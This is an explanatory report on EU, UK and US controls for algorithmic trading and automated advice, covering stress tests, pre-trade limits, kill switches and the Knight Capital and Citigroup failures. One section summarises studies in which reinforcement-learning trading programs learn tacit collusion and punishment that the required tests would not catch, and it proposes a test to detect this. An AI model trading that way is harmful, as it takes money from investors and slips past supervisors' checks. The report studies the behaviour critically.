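RTS 6 makes stress testing part of a firm's annual self-assessment, so the firm need not repeat it for each release. The firm doubles the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months and runs that load through its systems without disturbing live trading. It does the same with its highest trading volume from that period.

The rule doesn't specify whether to count messages by the day, the minute or the second, and the choice greatly affects how demanding the test is. Suppose Tern's broker handled 12.24 million messages on its busiest day, counting orders, changes, cancellations and the exchange's replies. That averages 400 a second over a trading day of eight and a half hours. In the busiest single second, just after a surprise interest-rate decision, it handled 9,000. If the broker doubles the daily total and spreads it evenly, the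 test runs at 800 messages a second, less than a tenth of the peak its systems have already handled. If it doubles the busiest second instead, the test runs at 18,000 messages a second.

RTS 6 gives no numerical pass mark either. Systems and controls must "withstand" the load, so the broker should write down beforehand what that means. A reasonable standard for this example might be:

- the system loses and duplicates no messages
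- the exchange's replies reach the algorithm within 50 milliseconds
- every order still goes through its pre-trade controls
- the kill switch cancels all open orders within one second while the load is running

Now suppose the system can process 15,000 messages a second and the test sends 18,000 a second for ten seconds. The queue grows by 3,000 messages a second and reaches 30,000, so the last message waits two seconds. The system fails the test, even though it hasn't crashed or lost any messages. An algorithm that waits two seconds to learn that the exchange has filled its order may send the order again. The broker should raise the system's capacity to at least 18,000 messages a second to prevent the queue, then repeat the test and check the other conditions.

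Doubling the trading volume is harder, because it involves every step from generating an order to processing the completed trade. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) acknowledges this and accepts "a reasonable level of assurance" that the systems would cope.

The six-month window is a weak point because a firm that had its busiest day in February and runs the test in September leaves that day out. Doubling the peak volume may also be too little after a quiet half-year, since volume can rise much further in a crash, as it did in May 2010. The test also measures only capacity, so an algorithm with no price limit could easily pass it.

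### Release in stages

Before release, the firm must set limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of exchanges it uses. The European Commission calls for "cautious limits" and closer monitoring at this stage, even for an algorithm that has already worked well on another exchange, but it gives no figures. Tern's broker might choose these:

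| Stage | Shares traded | Largest client order | Exchanges | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | 5 | £50,000 | 1 | Staff have checked every order against the design |
| Weeks 3 to 6 | 50 | £500,000 | 1 | No unexplained orders; costs close to the simulation |
| From week 7 | 350 | £5 million | 2 | None |

If Tern works on only one client order per share at a time, the broker has at most £250,000 of orders at risk in the first two weeks. If a fault makes Tern trade at prices 10% worse than it should, the loss is at most £25,000, which is affordable.

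Pilot trades are the only test in the sequence that involves real counterparties. They can reveal a delay or data problem that the simulator left out, but not what happens at full size. If a £5 million order moves the price by 0.5% and the effect is proportional to size, a £50,000 order moves it by 0.005%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Two weeks of trading may also pass without any market stress. For large orders in a bad market, the firm has to depend on its simulations and their assumptions about how others would react.

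The ten firms the FCA reviewed handled staged release better than any other part of testing. They released algorithms slowly and examined small pilot trades closely, and many gave an established algorithm the same scrutiny as a new one when they took it to a new market. A few lacked written procedures or a clear owner for each step. Care at this stage matters because earlier tests don't show whether staff will install the tested version correctly on every machine, which staff at Knight Capital, a US broker, failed to do in 2012.

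### Algorithms that learn to compete less

All these tests rely on the algorithm continuing to behave after release as it did in testing, which a learning algorithm may not do. A firm can avoid this problem by freezing the algorithm after training. However, freezing doesn't help if the algorithm learned something in training that the tests don't check for.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which two traders know an asset's true value. Each profits from the gap between that value and the market price. Heavy buying closes the gap and reduces both traders' profits, so they earn more together if both hold back. But each could earn more in any one round by buying more while the other holds back, so without a cartel to restrain them, both would buy heavily.

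The traders were programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program stores an estimate of the long-run profit from every order size in every situation. After each round it updates one estimate:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

Each program mostly chose the order with the highest estimate and sometimes picked one at random, doing so less often as training went on. The programs could not communicate with each other, and each received a reward only for its own profit. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of market conditions and stopped a session only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds, which took roughly 20 million to 50 billion rounds.

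When there was little random trading by others in the market, the two programs' profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. This was only about 10% above the competitive level, so even a perfect cartel would have earned only about 13% more than competitors. The money came from simulated investors who ignore short-term news, whom the researchers compare to private investors trading on chart patterns. These investors would also have lost money under competition, but less.

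The programs had learned to respond to each other through the price. Both traded cautiously unless the last price had moved a lot, which usually meant that one of them had traded heavily. Both then traded heavily in the next round and lost profit. Economists call this response punishment because it makes abandoning the cautious trading unprofitable. When the researchers forced one program to trade more for a single round, the punishment followed and mostly faded within two rounds. When they removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit fell to zero, which is good evidence that the link through prices had caused it.

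In markets with a lot of random trading, Dou and colleagues found that programs earned high profits without punishing each other, because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program correctly estimates that a heavy order is worth 100 on average, and estimates 97 for a cautious order. One unlucky round with a result of −300 lowers the estimate for the heavy order to 96. The program then switches to the cautious order and rarely tries the heavy one again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky result of 500 raises the estimate to 104, but the program keeps using the heavy order and later results correct the error. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and both programs drift towards caution, which keeps profits high for both.

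Koulouris and Campajola studied a task closer to Tern's. Two algorithms each had to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods, under the price equations above. If both sell ten units a period, each receives $987. If one moves ten units from the last period to the first, it receives $987.60 and the other receives $986.10. Each therefore has a reason to sell earlier, but both receive less if both do so.

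The researchers trained ten pairs of algorithms for 40,000 rounds, using a more modern method than Q-learning. Each algorithm could see its own stock holdings, its own past trades and the price history, but nothing about its rival. In all ten pairs, both algorithms ended with lower trading costs than competing sellers would have had, although they fell short of full cooperation. The researchers then froze the algorithms and forced one of each pair to make one profitable deviation at the start. The other responded by selling faster in periods two to five. In all 10,000 test cases, the deviating algorithm lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating. The responding algorithm did about as well as if it had ignored the deviation, and could have earned more with a milder response.

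These results come from small artificial markets. Koulouris and Campajola simulated two sellers and almost no random price movement. The responses they measured were far below one unit out of 100, so in a real market other people's trades would probably have hidden them. Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and in their model the extra profit shrinks as the number of traders grows. Learning algorithms can also compete hard if they are rewarded for it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) describes a simulated market maker that captured orders aggressively and narrowed the average spread. This is limited reassurance, because that market maker's goal was to minimise its opponent's profit, while a firm normally wants to maximise its own.

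Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there was no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the law, because competition authorities, as Dou and colleagues note, look for communication or shared intent and so would have little to act on. But the investors on the other side of these trades lose the same amount of money whether or not it is called collusion.

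### Would the required tests have caught it?

Pre-release tests would probably not detect trading programs that had learned to collude by trading with restraint. The programs' orders would conform to the exchange's rules, and restrained trading does not strain message capacity. A replay of old data contains no rival that adapts to the algorithm, so it would have no one to punish or cooperate with. In a pilot, the trades would be too small to affect a rival's behaviour much. Even full surveillance would show one firm trading patiently, as good execution algorithms are supposed to do.

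RTS 6 gives supervisors some basis for testing for collusion. Collusive trading needn't be disorderly, but the algorithm must also not behave "in an unintended manner", so a firm that didn't intend to collude would have little reason to object to such a test. The experiments suggest how to do it. The firm runs two copies of its algorithm in a simulated market, forces one to trade faster for a single period and compares the other's trades with those in a run without this change. It then repeats the exercise with past prices hidden. If the extra profit disappears, the algorithm was probably using those prices to deter its rival from competing.

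This test has two serious gaps. Real rivals run different algorithms, and only a supervisor could hope to collect them and test them together. The test would also miss the caution that comes from flawed learning, because the second copy doesn't respond to the first. Dou and colleagues could detect that caution because they had written the rules of their market and could calculate what competitors would earn. Nobody can reliably calculate this for the London Stock Exchange. Limiting what an algorithm remembers isn't a safe remedy, since Dou and colleagues warn that it could make the flawed learning worse.

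The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI trading as high-risk, so it adds no strict testing regime of its own, although the high-risk list is reviewed every year. ESMA instead relies on firms being able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, but even a perfect explanation might not be enough to reveal collusion. Each of Dou and colleagues' programs amounts to a table of 46,500 numbers, and a compliance officer could read all of them. The officer could accurately report that the program trades cautiously after a moderate price move and heavily after a large one, but would also need the other firm's table to recognise this as collusion.

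## Blocking bad orders and stopping a faulty system

Tests miss some faults, and people make mistakes even with software that works correctly. Firms therefore need pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that an order must pass before it reaches a market. They also need a kill switch for when those checks fail.

### The checks on each order

The European Commission lists the required controls in Article 15 of RTS 6. The settings below are ones that Tern's broker might choose.

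| Control | What it should stop | Setting for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders priced too far from the market | 3% from the last traded price; 5% over any ten minutes |
| Maximum order value | Orders worth too much money | £200,000 for each order sent to an exchange; £5 million for each client order |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for too many shares | 5% of the share's average daily volume |
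| Message limit | Floods of orders, changes and cancellations | 200 messages a second |
| Cap on repeated executions | An algorithm stuck in a loop | 400 trades for each client order |
| Credit limit | More exposure than the client or the firm can afford | £20 million for each client |

The price collar partly duplicates Tern's built-in pause, which triggers when the price moves 2%. The duplication is deliberate, because a fault in Tern could disable the pause.

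Value and volume limits also fail in different ways, so neither makes the other redundant. Suppose a share trades at £20 and a faulty data feed shows 20p. An order for 500,000 shares is worth £10 million, but the software values it at £100,000 and lets it through. A limit on the number of shares still works because it doesn't need a price. But relying only on one share limit for every stock would be crude, because an order for 10,000 shares is worth £5,000 at 50p each and £600,000 at £60 each.

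RTS 6 requires the system to disable itself when it reaches the cap on repeated executions, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If Tern usually trades in pieces of about £25,000, a £5 million client order takes about 200 trades, so after 400 something has probably gone wrong.

A credit check has to count orders still waiting in the market. Suppose a client with a £20 million limit has bought £15 million of shares and has £4 million of orders outstanding. A new order for £3 million would take the total to £22 million, so the broker should reject it. If the broker counted only completed trades, the total would come to £18 million and it would accept the order. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it.

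All six controls look at size, price, speed or credit, so none would stop a robo-adviser's order for its own group's more expensive funds.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

A hard block rejects an order, and neither the trader nor the trading desk can override it. A soft block warns the trader but lets them continue. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA says firms must use hard blocks for the limits in RTS 6, and it strongly recommends soft blocks at lower thresholds. A trader also shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting a rejected order into pieces that each fall under the limit.

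Firms sometimes have a good reason to exceed a limit, such as a very large client order agreed in advance. RTS 6 allows this for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. Approval takes time, and the market may move against the client while the order waits.

A soft block avoids that delay but works only if the trader reads the warning and thinks about it. ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override the block, such as re-entering the order details. It also wants monitoring staff to see the warnings, especially when an algorithm or trader triggers several.

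If Tern splits a mistaken £50 million client order into 2,000 pieces of £25,000, every piece passes the £200,000 limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to check both the original order (the parent order) and each piece (a child order). It also expects them to add up the pieces as the algorithm sends them and keep the total within the parent order, a check that would have prevented the most famous failure of a trading system.

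### Setting the limits

ESMA lets each firm set its own limits but expects it to have a written method based on quantitative data and to involve traders, risk managers and compliance staff. Tern's broker could start with its own records. Suppose Tern sent 100,000 orders to exchanges last quarter. Of these, 99% were below £60,000, 99.9% were below £120,000, and the largest was £170,000. A hard block at £200,000 would have rejected nothing. A soft block at £120,000 would have produced 100 warnings, or one or two each trading day. At £60,000 it would have produced 1,000, about 16 a day, and traders would soon have stopped reading them.

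A single limit doesn't suit every share. A £200,000 order is small for a large oil company but could be half a day's trading in a small manufacturer, so the volume limit depends on each share's average trading. Limits may also need to change with the market. A price collar set during a quiet spring may reject sensible orders in a volatile autumn, when clients most want to sell. If the broker loosens the collar, somebody has to remember to tighten it again later.

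ESMA expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the counts when they review the limits. If a control never triggers, it may be too loose, or nobody may have made a mistake. Firms can find out which by sending deliberately bad orders through a test system.

Past orders are a weaker guide when AI generates the trading signals that an ordinary algorithm then carries out. ESMA asks firms to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on, including those from reinforcement learning and generative AI. A model may signal a trade unlike any past order, so the firm also has to decide how much it could afford to lose.

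### The US market access rule

The American equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which brokers had to start following in July 2011. It covers brokers that trade for their customers, brokers that trade with their own money, and customers who send orders under a broker's name. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which contains the SEC's explanation of the rule, describes its purpose as systematically limiting the broker's financial exposure. Under the rule, a broker needs controls designed to prevent:

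- orders that exceed a pre-set credit limit for a customer or a capital limit for the whole firm
- orders with an excessive price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates
- orders that break rules a broker must satisfy before trading, or that involve securities the customer or broker may not trade

The controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, according to the release on the US government's govinfo site, so a broker can't simply rely on a hedge fund's own checks. The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

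The rule contains no figures. Mondaq reports that SEC staff guidance from April 2014 left the choice of credit and capital limits to the broker's "reasonable business judgment". This flexibility suits a market with brokers of very different sizes, but it makes a badly chosen limit harder to challenge than a missing one. The first enforcement case under the rule involved a missing limit.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

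Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's order router, SMARS, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The router received parent orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues.

The fault began years earlier. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, if activated, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

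In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for private investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time. Staff installed the new version on a few servers a day from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The staged release didn't expose the mistake because nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

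At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began sending staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

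Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. But those servers still held Power Peg too, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the rollback, often a sensible response to a bad release, spread the fault to them.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then the router had turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than half of trading during the incident, and the share price moved by more than 10%.

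Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router, but the fault was inside the router. A price control limited orders to within 9.5% of the best available price, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders, which Knight had received before the market opened. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any system that could stop an order. At the open, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

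### What an enforced limit would have saved

Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. Knight didn't lose the money at a steady rate, and part of the loss came from getting rid of the shares afterwards, but the average gives an idea of what each extra minute of diagnosis cost.

The unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and short sales, so they grew by about $148 million a minute on average. The final loss was 6.9% of that total. If the same percentage applied to smaller positions, an automatic stop would have had roughly these effects:

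| Limit on unwanted positions | Time until the router stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $50 million | 20 seconds | $3.5 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| No enforced limit | 45 minutes | $460 million |

These loss estimates are probably too high, because smaller positions would have moved prices less and been easier to sell. The time estimates are less certain, because the faulty orders may have started at a faster or slower rate than the average. A $2 million limit might have been impractical, because the same account temporarily held other kinds of positions and could have reached the limit on a normal day. But even a $500 million limit would have avoided more than 90% of the loss.

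A cap on repeated executions would have worked too. The router made an average of almost 19,000 trades for each customer order. A cap of 1,000 per order, far more than a small order needs, would have stopped it after at most 212,000 trades, about 5% of the actual number. The simplest remedy would have been to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a control the SEC found missing.

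Knight already had an automatic shutdown in one of its trading groups that switched off some strategies when their profit or loss reached a limit. So the firm knew how to connect a limit to its trading, but it hadn't asked whether the router needed the same protection. Its 2011 compliance review listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, an approach that was unlikely to reveal missing ones.

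Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Knight's trading loss was 38 times larger. If the risk of such a loss didn't persuade the firm to connect its limits, a somewhat larger fine probably wouldn't have either. A specific requirement that an examiner can check seems more useful than a larger fine.

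### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer made a typing error, and the bank's controls stopped most of the resulting orders. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) both describe the incident in detail.

On a British bank holiday, the trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The tool that traders sometimes used to build such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly. The screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $444 billion.

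The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right because the trader expected that number. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Rejected by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
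| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The controls stopped $255 billion of orders before any trading began. Stopping $7 billion of that was partly luck, because the trading system rejected those seven orders when data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday.

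The trader's choice of a slow algorithm prevented a much larger loss. The algorithm spreads sales over the day in line with the usual pattern of trading, so in 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the $189 billion. That was still 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The hard block on individual orders was set too high. It rejected any order above $2 billion, but the orders in this basket averaged only $1.3 billion. There was no hard block on the basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, which was set at $4 billion by 2022. Knight, too, had already been using its missing control in another part of the firm.

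The FCA concludes that a hard block on the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Such a block works only if the software can calculate the basket's total, and the soft block on the basket couldn't do so that morning because market data were missing. But another screen added up the individual orders, so a block based on that sum would have worked.

Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion block for baskets and cut the limit on individual orders to $250 million. The basket block would still accept an order 69 times larger than the trader intended. One extra zero would have produced a $580 million basket, which only the $100 million soft block could have caught. So the firm still needs soft blocks that traders take seriously.

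### Why the soft block failed

At 8:56 a.m. the trader received a single pop-up box with 711 warnings. It showed 18 lines at a time, so the trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read them all. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling, and chose to override.

According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks and the rest were soft. The box mixed the two, so a trader could easily miss that the system had rejected dozens of orders outright, which should have been a reason to stop and check. The most useful warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom of the list. It showed no value, only a note that the software couldn't find one for lack of market data. A safer design would reject a basket whose value it can't calculate.

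Traders had also seen this pop-up too often. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that they frequently received it because of problems with market data and price limits. When most warnings are false alarms, people get used to clicking through them. Two internal reviews that year found that managers of some of the bank's share-trading desks didn't monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks. If they had, they might have seen that the warnings no longer had much effect.

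More prominent warnings might not have been enough. After the override, a final confirmation box showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended $58 million, and the trader clicked "OK". A click doesn't indicate what amount the trader intended. If the box had required the trader to type the expected value, the software could have rejected the order when the amounts didn't match. Spending approvals for AI agents can fail in the same way if they require only a click.

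### Limits that nobody maintained

Citigroup's algorithm also suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far from where it stood when the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident in 2022. At 15%, the control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%. A temporary limit should expire on a set date, and the software should then restore the old one.

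The PRA's notice also describes a system that gave clients prices for derivatives, where traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval. Most of the changes weren't increases, and the traders didn't know they needed approval. But a limit that traders can change themselves isn't a hard block under ESMA's definition.

In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it. A software bug also switched off the router's checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single client order, and it generated more than a million before staff stopped it. An exchange noticed the problem first. Citigroup's monitoring did not flag the problem because it relied on an alert from one of the disabled controls.

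An outside reviewer later found that Citigroup tested its algorithms one system at a time and didn't follow an order through all the systems. A test of the whole route, run after the January change, might have shown that the router no longer rejected duplicates. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The PRA treated the case as especially serious because it had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls since 2018.

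### What supervisors found at other firms

The sharp fall in Nordic shares on the day of Citigroup's error led ESMA and national supervisors to examine pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (July 2025) reported the main finding, that most investment firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management. ESMA added in its 2026 briefing that firms often set up and governed the controls differently, and that their practices were "not always robust".

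So the common problem in the EU, as at Citigroup, seems to be weak controls more than missing ones. The non-binding briefing covers several of the weaknesses seen at Knight and Citigroup, including limits that traders can override, unchecked totals for child orders and thresholds that nobody reviews. Under the briefing, firms should also not rely on an exchange's controls, and a firm that buys trading software should help set its limits.

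In the US, FINRA examines brokers under the market access rule. Its annual reports from the early 2020s describe brokers that couldn't show why their limits were reasonable. Others raised a limit during the day without proper approval or didn't make sure it went back down, and some relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked. FINRA's December report still treated the rule as a separate topic (FINRA, 2025). Like the FCA's reviews, these reports can't show how common each weakness is.

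### What a kill switch can and cannot do

Under Article 12 of RTS 6, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange it uses. It must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm with several trading systems can combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as one decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any chosen group of them.

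If the only switch at Tern's broker cancelled every order, using it would also stop hundreds of valid orders from other clients, so staff would hesitate. A switch that cancelled only Tern's orders would do less harm if used by mistake, so staff would probably use it sooner.

A kill switch doesn't reverse completed trades. If Knight had disconnected its router after ten minutes, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions and lost perhaps $100 million, assuming both grew at their average pace. Citigroup's trader prevented further sales by cancelling the basket, but that didn't reverse the $1.4 billion already sold. A firm has to trade out of such positions, possibly at bad prices.

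Stopping a system can also create risk. Suppose a market maker buys £10 million of an ETF and sells the underlying shares to protect itself against a fall in the market. If someone uses the switch when the firm has sold only £6 million of shares, the other £4 million of the ETF is unprotected, and a 3% fall costs the firm £120,000. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to have another way of managing their orders and positions after a shutdown, and to be able to shut down without disrupting the market.

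Citigroup had a similar problem in May 2018, though it hadn't used a kill switch. A client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. An exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff split the buy order and resubmitted 2 million shares of it in time, but they didn't notice that the sell order had been rejected until the closing auction was over. The bank bought shares without selling any and lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked properly, but nobody had linked the two orders.

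Most importantly, someone has to realise that the firm's own system is at fault. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds and real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge and an independent risk function. Citigroup's algorithm produced 284 alerts about large orders in the first six seconds. The team that normally watched them was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trade. That desk didn't escalate the alerts, and as prices fell, its staff called other desks and read the news to find out what was happening.

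A second monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order. After first noticing something odd, the trader had needed three and a half minutes and several attempts to cancel. At the average pace of selling, that delay added about $350 million to the sales.

Knight's staff knew by the time the market opened that something was wrong, but they had no instructions on when to disconnect the router. They understandably tried to repair it first, since disconnecting a healthy router would have stopped trading for many customers. A firm can work out in advance how sure its staff should be of a fault before disconnecting a system. Suppose a needless stop costs £20,000, a real fault costs £500,000 a minute, and staff need five minutes to find out whether the fault is real.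 Waiting costs £2.5 million if it is, so stopping at once has the lower expected cost if the chance of a real fault is above about 0.8%.

Staff under pressure are unlikely to make that calculation, and they may expect more blame for a needless stop than for five minutes of investigation. The firm should therefore write down the trigger for stopping or let the software act on it. Tern could stop automatically once it has traded 1% more shares than the client ordered, and its operators would only have to decide when it is safe to restart.

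## Testing whether automated advice does what clients are told

An automated adviser could put the money for next year's school fees into shares, and no pre-trade control would stop it. A reviewer has to test the advice itself to find this kind of failure. Reviewers usually invent clients, work out how the service should treat them, and check whether it does.

### Invented clients

The reviewer may be a compliance officer, an outside consultant or a regulator's examiner. The work has four steps:

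1. Write down how the service should treat a range of clients, using the firm's own documents.
2. Enter those clients into a copy of the live service and record what it recommends.
3. Recompute each recommendation separately from the documented formula.
4. Follow the accounts through to the trades and compare them with what the firm tells clients.

The first two steps take little effort because the questionnaires are short. The tools reviewed for FINRA's *Report on Digital Investment Advice* in 2016 asked clients between four and twelve questions. Eight questions with four possible answers each give 65,536 combinations, and a computer can run them all. A person then needs to look only at the results that break a rule, such as a client who needs the money within a year but gets mostly shares.

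A reviewer can also run a paired test by entering two clients who differ in one answer, such as whether they need the money in two years or in twenty. If both get the same portfolio, the software may not be using that answer.

Deciding what counts as a correct recommendation is harder. FINRA cites a 2015 comparison in which seven digital advisers each recommended a portfolio for the same imaginary 27-year-old saving for retirement. The proportion in equities ranged from 51% to about 90%. If equities fell by 40% and nothing else changed, the portfolio with the least in equities would lose about 20% and the one with the most about 36%. Both could be defensible for someone almost four decades from retirement. It is therefore much easier for a reviewer to show that a firm departed from its own method than to show that the method is bad. A recommendation can also follow the published method exactly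 and still favour the firm, as Schwab's large cash allocations did.

An examiner can repeat the third step with real clients. In September 2017 the SEC's examiners drew up a request for 66 items from robo-advisers, which Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints in redacted form. One item is a spreadsheet of every client account with the client's date of birth, income, net worth and risk level. Another is the formula that produces the risk level. An examiner who also had the clients' questionnaire answers could recalculate every risk level and list the accounts that don't match.

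The examiners also asked firms for the reports they use to find clients with inconsistent answers and to check whether their models work as clients were told. They also requested a description of changes to the live code for assessing risk and managing portfolios.

### A client whose answers conflict

Plover, an invented automated adviser, gives each answer between 1 point (cautious) and 5 points (bold). Dana, an invented client with $30,000, answers as follows:

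| Question | Dana's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| When will you need the money? | In two years, for a deposit on a house | 1 |
| How old are you? | 29 | 5 |
| How secure is your income? | Fairly secure | 4 |
| What matters most to you? | The highest possible return | 5 |
| What would you do if your investments fell by 20%? | Sell everything | 1 |

Dana's total is 16. Plover puts clients with 10 to 14 points into a portfolio with 40% in shares, and clients with 15 to 19 points into one with 60%. Dana therefore gets $18,000 of shares. If shares fell by 35% before she bought the house, and her bonds kept their value, she would lose $6,300.

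The last two answers contradict each other, because someone who would sell everything after a 20% fall probably shouldn't be seeking the highest possible return. Adding up the points hides the contradiction, since a 5 and a 1 count the same as two 3s. FINRA found firms that averaged contradictory answers this way and called it "a poor practice". Other firms used the more cautious answer, which FINRA considered better, though it may still not be what the client wants. If Plover scored both answers as 1, Dana's total would be 12, she would hold 40% in shares, and the same fall would cost her $4,200.

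That is still a lot to lose from a house deposit. The larger conflict is between Dana's appetite for risk and her ability to bear it. FINRA calls these risk willingness and risk capacity, and expects brokers to assess both. Suppose Dana corrects her last answer and says she would hold on through a fall, which scores 4. The contradiction disappears, but her total rises to 19 and she still gets 60% in shares. A points total lets her age and optimism outweigh her need for the money in two years. A cap would work better. If Plover limited shares to 20% for any money needed within three years, Dana would lose $2,100 in the same fall, whatever her other answers were.

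The reviewer should set the pass condition before running the test. Here, Plover should show Dana her two contradictory answers and ask which is right. If she doesn't resolve the contradiction, Plover should pass her to a person or decline to advise her. Plover fails if it produces a portfolio while the contradiction is unresolved.

Now suppose Plover's website does promise the 20% cap. The reviewer's spreadsheet gives Dana 20% in shares, but the live service gives her 60%. This happens because a designer changed one of the questionnaire's choices from "under 3 years" to "0–3 years", and the rule that applies the cap still checks for the old wording. Plover's own automated test continues to pass because it uses the old wording too. Reading the website and the code wouldn't reveal the fault, since the cap appears in both. It shows up only when a client answers the questionnaire through the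 same screen that other clients use.

### What regulators asked for

Between 2016 and 2018, four regulators set out what they expected of automated advisers or reported on how the firms were doing. Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, published its guide, *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (RG 255), in 2016. Britain's FCA published its findings in *Automated investment services* in 2018.

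| | FINRA, 2016 | ASIC, 2016 | SEC staff, 2017 | FCA, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting answers | Resolve them; averaging is poor practice | Let the client correct them, contact the client, or decline to advise | Consider alerting the client or flagging the answers for review | No specific point |
| Debt | Consider whether the client should pay it off before investing | Turn away clients who want advice on debt if the service can't give it | Don't imply a full financial plan if it leaves out debts | Improve the information collected on debts and other outgoings |
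| Testing | Before use and regularly afterwards | Written test plan, cases and results, before launch and regularly afterwards | Consider written policies on testing before and after release | Consider whether testing of the results is adequate |
| Changes to the software | No specific point | Prevent unauthorised access; keep records of changes for seven years | Consider telling clients about changes that may materially affect their portfolios | No specific point |
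| After a fault | No specific point | Suspend the advice, find the affected clients and compensate them | No specific point | Consider what to do about unsuitable recommendations |

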